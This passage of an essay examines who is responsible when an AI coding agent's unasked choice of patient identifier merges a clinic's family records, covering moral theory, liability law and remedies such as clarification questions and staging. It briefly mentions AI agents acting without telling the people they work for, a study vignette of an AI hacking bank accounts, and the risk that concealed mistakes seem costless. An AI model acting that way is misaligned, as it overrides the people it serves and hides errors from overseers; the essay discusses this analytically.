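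A procedure can also make more than one agent responsible. In a larger example, six factories take turns choosing among three lakes. Each factory can use only two of the lakes, with two factories assigned to each pair, and fish die only if four factories use the same lake. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can guarantee safety by having its factories use three different lakes, since only two of the other agent's factories can reach any given lake. If fish die, both agents are responsible because each could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, a division among just k agents can do so too.

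By this definition, the clinic had no responsibility gap. The manager counts as responsible because she could have prevented the harm by refusing every system the agent offered. The definition gives this strange result because it requires control but not knowledge.

A small change to the example makes the manager's knowledge matter again. Suppose the agent chooses mobile numbers or record numbers as the identifier, and the manager then approves or refuses the system. Suppose also that it is harmful to approve a system that merges records or to refuse one that keeps them apart. In principle, the manager can always avoid harm by refusing the first kind and approving the second. But both look the same in her test, so any rule she can follow must give them the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. If responsibility requires a strategy that a person could knowingly follow, the manager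 doesn't have one. Neither does the agent, because the manager might refuse a good system. The responsibility gap returns. Showing the manager which identifier the system uses, and what that means for families, would close it without moving any decision to someone else.

### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, an organisation can easily and wrongly put all the blame on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

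One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and made mistakes that worsened the accident, but they were relying on a control panel that other people had designed. The clinic manager could end up in the same position. She signed the approval, the family knows her name, and "the manager failed to test it properly" is a simpler explanation than one involving an agent's unstated guess, the company that built the agent and a receptionist nobody asked.

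Ordinary people don't always blame the human, though. In experiments published in March 2026, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* asked British and American participants to read short stories about a user and an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. They rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. One experiment varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. These were the average ratings:

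| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The middle row is closest to the clinic, and participants there blamed the AI considerably more than the user. An earlier experiment with 50 participants had almost the same result, with average blame of 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The paper reports 159 recruits for the three-way comparison, but its group sizes add up to 162. This discrepancy is unlikely to explain differences this large.

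This doesn't refute Elish, because her operators were at the controls when things went wrong, whereas the user in these stories made a harmless request and then took no further part. The AI in the stories also committed a crime, and participants often cited its apparent intention or its rule-breaking to explain their ratings. Storing a phone number is neither criminal nor obviously wrong, so people might blame the clinic's agent less and its manager more.

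The ratings can't settle who is responsible. Participants gave the AI substantial blame, but if Porter and colleagues are right, it can't deserve any. The user's average blame also fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, even though the user had made the same request in both versions. How a company describes its product might therefore change how much its customers are blamed, but it can't change how much blame they deserve. The paper presents its findings as a description of people's intuitions, not as a guide to who ought to be held responsible. Those intuitions still matter in practice because they may influence juries and public debate.

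### Owing an answer without being at fault

The family may want an explanation more than someone to blame. Maximilian Kiener, who helped develop the account of anticipatory oversight, argues that a person can owe an explanation even when she has done nothing wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from legal offences that don't require intention or carelessness. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to people who use AI agents.

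On this view, the father and daughter have a moral power over the manager. By asking why their records merged, they place her under a duty to respond. She might deny that the system caused the problem, or argue that preventing it was outside her role. She might justify the design as the right one, or concede that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have overcome. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify what happened nor excuse it.

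David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. If the manager could not have known about shared phones, she could not have acted on that reason, so she has nothing to explain. Kiener replies, as Baum and colleagues report, that even if the manager had no chance to respond to this particular danger when it arose, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against mixed-up records in general. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against a harm. Anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has had that earlier chance, even if she used it perfectly.

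Strict answerability resembles tracing in going back to an earlier moment, but it requires only an opportunity at that moment, where tracing requires a fault. It therefore avoids the question of how specific the manager's foresight had to be. However, it can't establish that she deserves blame, so it doesn't refute the conclusion of the numbered argument.

Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is also responsible, so the manager and the company that built the agent can both be fully answerable for the same harm. This offers some protection against a moral crumple zone, because the company can't escape its own duty to explain by pointing to her signature. It also means that the family may have to ask two parties, each of whom knows only part of the story. The manager might be able to say little more than that the agent chose mobile numbers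 and she didn't notice. Baum and colleagues hold that relatives still have a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its choice, but in that case the right is worth less to the family.

The matplotlib case exposes two other limits. Baum and colleagues base the duty to answer on a person's role, such as surgeon or driver, and it isn't obvious what role a person takes on by starting an agent as an experiment. Running software that deals with strangers under its own name could count as a role, but Baum and colleagues would need to specify that. The other limit is practical, because the person affected may not know whom to ask. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. He could complain to an identifiable publisher, which withdrew the article and admitted the error. With the agent,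 he had nobody to ask until its operator chose to come forward, and even then the operator remained anonymous and did not explain why they had left it running.

Daniel Tigard goes further than Kiener and denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people can hold one another responsible in flexible ways, so a harm that doesn't meet the conditions for one form may still meet those for another. The family can demand an explanation, insist on repairs and expect the clinic to change how it commissions software. Who must pay for the repairs is a separate legal question.

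This disagreement is partly about words, since Tigard's claim that some form of responsibility always remains is compatible with Matthias's claim that blame sometimes doesn't. The substantive question is whether it is bad when nobody is to blame. When lightning burns down a house, nobody is to blame, and nobody's moral practices are at fault. A gap is troubling only if the harm seems to call for blame, as it does when people created the risk and profited from it.

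The clinic falls between these cases. The manager may have tested too little for a system that held medical notes, and the company may have sold an agent that made a dangerous guess without reporting it. Neither fault is as large as the harm that could follow if a doctor read the father's record and missed the daughter's allergy. The argument that nobody is fully to blame is therefore probably right, but the manager or the company may still have done something wrong.

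## Where the law places liability

A court can order someone to pay for a harm even if nobody deserves the full blame for it. Liability depends on what the injured person can prove, and against whom.

Suppose the mix-up at the clinic leads to an injury. A doctor opens the shared history, thinks the daughter's allergy note is about her father, and prescribes her penicillin. The daughter has a severe reaction, spends a week in hospital and sues. She can claim against the clinic, the company that provides the agent, or both. Either might reply that the harm followed a long series of decisions that no person made.

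### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the daughter must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and by that failure caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A clinic clearly owes its patients a duty of care. If the clinic employs the doctor and he was careless, the clinic is also liable for his carelessness, and the daughter may not need to mention the software.

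If she does rely on the software, the main dispute will be whether the manager took enough care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a system that merges relatives' records has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury worth $300,000, so the expected loss is $300. Asking the receptionist about shared phones costs perhaps $5 of her time and is clearly worth it. Paying a developer $800 to review the database isn't, unless the review would catch other faults too.

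The formula is only useful for precautions that a reasonable manager would have thought of. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what the defendant did about them. With AI, knowledge of the risks is split between companies. The developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the use but may never hear about the weaknesses. At the clinic, each defendant could plead ignorance of what the other knew.

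Courts don't require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned a boy playing there. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. Likewise, a clinic can foresee that a patient may get the wrong medicine if their records are mixed up with someone else's, even if it could not have predicted how the mix-up would happen.

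The defendants might also argue that a later event broke the chain of causation. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, limits liability in such cases to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Commissioning a records system carelessly is dangerous because the system might mix up patients and a doctor might rely on it. Since both happened, neither the agent's choice of identifier nor the doctor's mistake would normally break the chain, however many steps lay between them. The answer might be different if the agent had broken into another company's computers to look up patients' addresses.

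California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The clinic could therefore argue that no reasonable manager would have thought of shared phones, and the daughter would still have to prove carelessness.

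Her negligence claim against the agent's provider is harder. She would have to show that a reasonable company would have made the agent ask before making such a choice. The provider holds the evidence for that, such as test results and other customers' complaints. American procedure lets her demand relevant documents before trial, but many European countries give claimants much less access.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to reduce this problem. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims in Europe therefore still depend on each country's rules.

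### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. The word "agent" makes it tempting to extend this rule to software. To hold the clinic liable this way, the daughter would have to prove that the wrongdoer was the clinic's employee or agent and committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) within the scope of its job.

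A claim that the clinic is vicariously liable for the model's actions would fail at the first step, because the model isn't legally an agent. Mukherjee and Chang explain that American law defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that both sides must agree to the relationship, which a language model can't genuinely do. The model also owns nothing and owes nobody a legal duty, so it can't commit a tort for which the clinic could be held liable.

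Mukherjee and Chang see an "enterprise responsibility gap" here, because a company can profit from an AI system's actions and avoid paying for the harm they cause. This gap exists for claims that depend on vicarious liability, but not for all claims. The daughter can still sue the clinic for its own carelessness.

Gabison and Xian describe two such claims in American law. Negligent selection means choosing someone for a task without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor them reasonably. They apply both to AI agents, although they accept that no true agency relationship exists. The claims don't require one, because a clinic can also be careless in choosing or supervising a machine. If the clinic's agent handed the database to a second agent, Gabison and Xian would treat that choice as a matter of supervision. A longer chain of agents therefore gives the clinic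 more to supervise and doesn't by itself excuse the clinic.

If a human freelance developer had done the work, the daughter could sue the developer, who may have insurance. She generally could not hold the clinic vicariously liable for the developer's mistakes, because clinics usually hire freelance developers as independent contractors. When software does the work, she can sue only the people and companies involved with it.

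Courts have so far looked for a person or company to hold responsible for what software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California accepted in 2024 that a company whose software screens job applicants could be the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. In May 2025, the court let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither case involved an AI agent making a long series of its own decisions.

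Contracts raise a separate problem. If the clinic's agent signs a two-year deal with a text-message provider, the clinic could say that no authorised person agreed to it. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting that would usually bind the user anyway, but not if the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, but this one shows how a rule can assign an AI system's acts to its user without treating the system as a person.

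### Product liability in the United States

A product claim avoids the question of whether the software was an agent. According to Gabison and Xian, American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Courts often treat product liability as strict, so a maker can be liable even if it was careful. For design defects, however, they may ask whether a better design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless.

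An obviously better design for the booking system would have given each patient a separate record number. But no company sold the system to the clinic, so the daughter would have to argue that the agent itself was defective. She would need evidence that the company could have used an alternative design, in which the agent stops before choices like this one, and that such an agent would still have been useful.

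The provider may also deny that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling is preliminary and binds no other court, but other claimants can cite it.

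### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product. It covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by an official correction in May 2026. A booking system that the clinic launches on or before that date stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear what counts as a product. Member states must have their national laws ready by 9 December 2026.

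The new directive also changes who counts as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or has one designed or manufactured. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. On a plain reading, a private clinic that has an agent build its booking system becomes the system's manufacturer on launch day and would be liable for a defect even if its manager had been careful. Courts have not yet applied these definitions, and the clinic's lawyers would probably argue that lawmakers had larger companies in mind.

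Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the daughter can recover only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. Her hospital stay qualifies, but the merged record alone does not, because the clinic uses it professionally. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself either. The father, whose appointments his daughter can now read, would have to rely on data protection law. That law allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but a controller such as the clinic can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible.

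The daughter must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Relatives sharing a phone is a foreseeable use, so she has a good argument that the finished system is defective. She doesn't have to explain how the agent came to choose the mobile number, because a strict liability claim concerns the product, however long the chain that produced it.

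If she needs evidence, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant material. It must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require a clear presentation. This could help with an agent's log, which might otherwise arrive as thousands of unreadable pages. The court must also presume certain facts unless the defendant rebuts them:

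| Presumption | When it applies | How it might work for the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The defendant withholds the build log |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A national rule requires a separate identifier for each patient |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Doubtful, because the system worked as designed |
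| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A patient gets the wrong medicine after a record mix-up |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the point is likely | Experts can't establish why the agent didn't ask |

The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and under them a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings. However complex the system, she must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

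The directive is less clear about the liability of the agent's provider. Its recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers, including those that supply software over the internet, and state that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But they exclude "mere source code" from the definition of a product, and the agent delivered source code. The daughter could argue that the agent itself was defective, or that the working software it produced was a defective component of the clinic's system.

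The provider would have a defence to the component claim if the defect came from the design of the clinic's system or from the clinic's instructions. This defence normally protects a supplier who builds what a customer specifies. Here, the manager specified nothing about identifiers and the agent designed the system, so the defence seems weak. It would be stronger if she had asked for mobile numbers herself.

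If the provider is liable, the manager's approval doesn't reduce what the provider owes the daughter, because the directive rules out any reduction on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. A court may reduce her compensation for her own fault, but sharing a phone with her father hardly counts as fault. The provider also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to her.

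The right to compensation could expire before a slow cascade causes harm. It normally lasts ten years after the product went on the market or into service, or 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. If the clinic had used the system for 11 years before the first allergic reaction, the daughter might have no product claim even if she sued the next day.

### The overseer as a liability sponge

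The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversight, monitoring the system, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting incidents.

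These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

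Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to the clinic's project. The finished booking system is an ordinary database with a login and might contain no AI. The Act does cover the agent that built it, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act never defines the word "agent". The paper's survey of common uses lists recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents it lists only transparency duties under the Act. A coding agent can therefore make a choice with serious consequences for patients without triggering either article.

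Mandatory human oversight can also harm the overseer. The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs legal responsibility for failures she could not realistically prevent. For example, a provider might supply a stop button and instructions to review every output, and the deployer might assign an employee to do the reviewing. If something goes wrong, both can point out that the employee could have stopped the system and didn't. This is the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the failure takes the blame.

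Mukherjee and Chang give a criminal example, *People v. Riad*, in which a driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after his car was involved in a fatal crash while he was using Tesla's Autopilot. Personal responsibility is easier to argue here than for an office worker who approves an agent's output, because a driver has a steering wheel and a clear duty to watch the road. Still, the case shows that using an automated system does not necessarily protect a person from criminal liability.

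How much responsibility the overseer bears depends on the kind of claim. Under the new product liability directive, a third party's failure, including hers, doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured patient. In a negligence case, however, her signature may be the clearest evidence of carelessness, and a claimant could use the AI Act's list of duties to show what she failed to do. Her employer will usually pay the damages, but she could still lose her job. A fair court would have to ask whether she had a real choice in giving her approval.

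### Treating human and AI contributions as equivalent

Mukherjee and Chang object that these routes all begin by asking who did what. They argue that tort law has worked for AI because the user reliably controlled the output, the manufacturer could reliably foresee the uses and dangers, or both. An agent can weaken both conditions, since the user doesn't choose its steps and it may drift into work nobody designed it for. They imagine an agent built to draft contracts that gradually takes on financial forecasting. After a costly error, the maker says the customer used it outside its purpose, and the customer says the agent had shown it could do the job.

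Mukherjee and Chang doubt that better logs would solve the problem they call unmappability, because logs record inputs and outputs but not how the system adapted internally. They propose functional equivalence, which means that the law should treat the human's and the AI's contributions alike when it assigns rights and responsibility if reasonable record-keeping can't separate them. They present this as a practical default and deny that people and machines are morally equal.

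Copyright law would presume that the person who directed a work is its author. For harms in high-risk fields, developers would face strict liability, and the organisations that deploy AI would be liable for harm from their operations. Companies that tested and monitored their systems properly could owe less. For common, smaller harms, a fund could pay victims regardless of who was at fault, as the American vaccine injury programme does.

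The strongest objection is that counting human and AI contributions alike does very little to justify this allocation of liability, because it doesn't establish which human should pay. In copyright, Mukherjee and Chang give the rights to the person who directed the work. If the same rule applied to harm, the clinic manager would bear the loss, which they want to avoid. They place liability on developers and deploying organisations instead by relying on a different principle, that liability should fall on whoever can best control the risk in advance. That principle would support strict liability even if every contribution were perfectly traceable.

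Tort law also doesn't require the separation of contributions that they think has become impossible. Courts regularly hold several defendants liable for one injury without deciding which part each one caused. At the clinic, a good log could separate the contributions without settling who should pay.

Their argument is more persuasive as a warning about the burden of proof. If victims must reconstruct an agent's behaviour, some valid claims will fail, and the companies best able to explain that behaviour will benefit when it stays obscure. The European presumptions address the same problem more narrowly by letting a court proceed despite missing or incomprehensible evidence, while the defendant can still produce better evidence. Mukherjee and Chang concede that their proposal concerns capabilities still being developed and that their analysis focuses on American law.

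### Who pays and who could have prevented the harm

The clinic will probably pay first. The daughter knows its name, it owed her a duty of care, and it may be the manufacturer of its own software. If the agent's provider is also liable under the European directive, she can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so the provider's contract with the clinic may still leave the clinic with the whole bill.

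The provider, however, may have been able to prevent the harm at a lower cost. Gabison and Xian discuss the theory that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. They note that users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent or change how it works. Providers object that they can't predict what customers will do with their agents and so can't estimate the risk. Once the law is clear, the two sides could in principle settle this by contract, but a small clinic is unlikely to negotiate terms with a large AI company.

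In the example with an expected loss of $300 per project, suppose a question from the agent about shared phones costs the clinic $5 in time and halves the risk, saving $150 in expected losses. The receptionist could have answered the question, but only the provider could have made the agent ask it by default. The provider gains directly from making that change if it bears the losses, but if clinics bear them, the provider gains only if customers notice the difference and choose a safer agent. The clinic can buy insurance so that the daughter still receives her money, but the insurance won't make the agent ask the next clinic about shared phones.

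## How later choice can be protected

A responsibility cascade needs four conditions at once, so removing any one of them prevents it. Most remedies act mainly on one condition:

| Condition | Possible remedies | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guidance leaves important questions open | The agent asks before guessing, and people reserve some decisions for themselves | Tests of asking, mostly with simulated users | Interruptions |
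| The agent's decisions become hard to undo | Staged launches, parallel versions, pausing dependent work | Simulations of pausing | Delay and duplicate work |
| The person doesn't understand in time | Lists of assumptions, decision records, plan review | Small studies with people, with mixed results | Reading time and false confidence |
| The person answers for the result | Time, authority and expertise for that person, and a route for complaints | Mostly proposals | Staff time |

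The last condition is different because patients are better off when somebody at the clinic answers to them. The remedy is to give that person enough power to justify holding her to account.

### When an agent should ask

Suppose an agent reaches a choice that its instructions leave open. Let p be the chance that the person would choose differently if she understood the options. Changing the choice costs E now and L later, and interrupting her costs c. If the agent asks, the expected cost is c + pE. If it goes ahead and she discovers the choice later, the expected cost is pL. Asking is therefore cheaper when

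p(L − E) > c.

For the patient identifier, suppose there is a 20% chance that the clinic manager would want something other than mobile numbers. Changing the identifier on the first day takes an hour at most. Two and a half months after launch it takes 120 hours, of which 20 go on reworking the software and 100 on sorting out mixed histories. An interruption takes a quarter of an hour. In hours, the expected saving from asking is

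0.2 × (120 − 1) = 23.8,

which is far more than 0.25, so the agent should ask.

The manager is more likely to dislike the colour of the confirmation button, say with a 40% chance. But changing the colour takes three minutes now and twelve minutes later, so the expected saving is only

0.4 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.06

hours, or less than four minutes. The agent should pick a colour and carry on.

Neither answer depends on a precise estimate of p. Asking the manager about the identifier is worthwhile even if there is only a 1 in 400 chance that she disagrees. The button isn't worth asking about even if she is certain to disagree, because asking would take her fifteen minutes and save her only nine.

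Larger errors can still make the rule fail. An agent that never considers relatives who share a phone may put p at zero. It may also underestimate L by counting only the time it needs to rewrite the code, because most of the 120 hours are human work that it never sees. If it thinks a later change would take 1.5 hours, the expected saving falls to 0.1 hours and it goes ahead.

The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually notices the problem. If the clinic never discovers its merged records, nobody spends 120 hours on repairs, and the loss is whatever harm the patients suffer. An agent that estimated L from past repair times would then learn the wrong lesson, because its most successful concealed mistakes would appear to cost nothing. A better estimate of the later loss is

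dL + (1 − d)H,

where d is the chance that somebody notices and H is the harm if nobody does. Expressing an allergic reaction in hours is difficult, so a clinic might simply require a question whenever a choice could mix up two patients.

The agent must also phrase the question so that the person can answer it. It should ask the manager about relatives who share a phone, not about the database's primary key.

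Finally, the rule applies to one choice at a time. Ten small questions might each save 0.2 hours, which is too little to justify ten interruptions. Together they would save two hours, so the agent should ask them all in one half-hour conversation.

### Tests of asking

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version of the rule. The agent estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it knew the answer to a question. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking and asks only if the result is positive.

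*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also allows for corrections after the agent has acted. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act on each, and compares the average with the result of acting at once and being corrected later. When corrections are easy (a small L), asking first has less benefit.

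One test involved household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A system trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, a more conventional agent built on GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification when set to reason for longer. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check what the user meant.

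Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead. Looking one step ahead is a serious limitation in a cascade, because changing the identifier gets harder over several later steps. In the household test, REVOIR asked all its questions before starting work, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a question that arose halfway through.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied timing directly. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the agent's work, much like the experiment suggested earlier for the clinic. The study covered 84 task variants, four models and more than 6,000 runs. These are the results for one set of short tasks involving software tools, expressed as the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

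| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Missing rules stayed useful for longer. On code-repair tasks, agents had a success rate of 0.81 when they received a missing rule after 10% of the work and 0.68 when they received it after 90%, compared with 0.56 when they never received it. The requirement to keep relatives' records apart is a rule, but it shapes the database from the start, so it might lose value as quickly as information about the goal does.

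Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. The code-repair result contradicts this, and when information about goals was supplied late, the results were almost identical to the baseline. Each group of tool tasks was also small, with between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model. The evidence that early answers help is stronger than the evidence that late ones do harm.

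In 300 further sessions, agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These agents often asked about goals too late to get most of the benefit, though newer models may have better timing.

### Pausing only the work that depends on the answer

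While an agent waits for an answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If the clinic's agent had asked about shared phones, it could have written the reminders and set up the opening hours in the meantime, but it would have had to hold back the patient table, the import, the login and the reception screen. Pausing only the dependent work keeps the choice from becoming harder to reverse without leaving the agent idle.

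*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. In the model, having more independent work can give an agent more reason to ask early, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In one worked example, a single extra unit of independent work makes asking at once the better choice and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often may therefore be managing its time better.

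The best order for answering questions also depends on all the agents that are waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with two questions. One is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. The other is less urgent, and its agent will probably need help. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third question arrives that only she can answer, she should start with the less urgent of the first two and let the agent with the urgent question search. The cost of an interruption, c, therefore can't be a fixed number for someone who supervises many agents.

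Their method for choosing among searching, asking and working came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost, on average, across 864 simulated cases. It cost 18% to 31% less than three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a small trial of AI agents handling purchasing tasks. But the model assumes that agents know the relevant probabilities, that every answer is correct, and that each agent already knows what information it lacks and which work can continue without it. The clinic's agent didn't meet the last assumption, because it didn't recognise the identifier as an open question.

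*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow that makes agents look for such questions. Before carrying out a plan, an agent must review it for ambiguities. If it finds an unresolved choice with serious consequences, it asks before starting any work that depends on the answer. It also records ambiguities and changes of plan, and reviews them before reporting that it has finished. The review gives the agent a set time to look for its own guesses, but the agent still has to recognise them.

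### Keeping the way back open

Staging reduces the damage from guesses that nobody catches. The agent can build on a copy of the data, release the system to a few patients first, and keep the old appointment book in use until the new system has proved reliable. Sumner similarly merged Bun's new code without immediately releasing it to ordinary users.

Suppose the clinic runs both appointment books for two weeks, which takes 10 hours of double entry. If a mix-up is found during that time, repairs take 25 hours instead of 120. If there is a 20% chance that mobile numbers are the wrong choice, and the trial is certain to reveal the problem, the expected repair time falls from 24 hours to 5, a saving of 19 hours. If the trial has only a 50% chance of revealing the problem, the expected repair time is 14.5 hours, and the saving of 9.5 hours is slightly less than the time spent on double entry.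 The clinic should therefore make sure the trial includes families who share a phone, though it can do so only if it already knows that shared phones can cause mix-ups.

The engineering term "rolling back" can make software actions sound more reversible than they are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that restoring a saved copy of the files doesn't recall a message or cancel a release that other people have copied. It recommends classifying actions in advance by whether people can reverse them, pause them, compensate for them or do none of these. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

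An agent can also build alternatives in parallel. On the first day, the agent could make two small versions of the reception screen, one using mobile numbers and the other using separate record numbers, and show the manager how each handles a father and daughter who share a phone. She would then see an option that was not visible in the single finished system. An agent can produce the second version with little extra work, but the manager needs more time to compare the two.

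Two versions from the same model may also share a mistaken assumption, and adding more agents doesn't necessarily fix this. Jang and Sundar (2026) warn in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that users may treat agreement among several agents as confirmation, even when the agents rely on the same assumptions. A useful alternative has to differ on something the person cares about, such as who gets a separate record.

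### Showing people what the agent assumed

A decision record preserves an alternative that the agent didn't build. For the clinic, it might read: "Patients are identified by mobile number. I rejected separate record numbers because the clinic already has everyone's phone number. This design will likely fail for relatives who share a phone. Nothing depends on it yet, and changing it today would take under an hour." Unlike the database file, the record separates the agent's guess from the manager's instructions. It would also help her explain the design to the family later.

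The line about who the design might fail would have helped most, but it was also the hardest for the agent to write. The agent could have had a sensible reason for rejecting record numbers and still not considered relatives. Filling in that line would at least have made it consider patients who don't fit the design.

Longer records don't reliably improve review. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a longer form required AI reviewers to copy out a score for the alternative they recommended before deciding. Across 288 cases, one model's exactly correct answers fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34. The second model, however, followed the rules in 94% of cases, down from 99%, and 38 of its 288 answers on the longer form failed an automatic format check. People might respond differently.

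Jang and Sundar recommend showing users the planned steps and assumptions before work starts, when correcting them is easiest. They also recommend that agents state their uncertainties and let users choose when to see explanations, since current displays can contain too many steps to review. Their position paper does not test these ideas.

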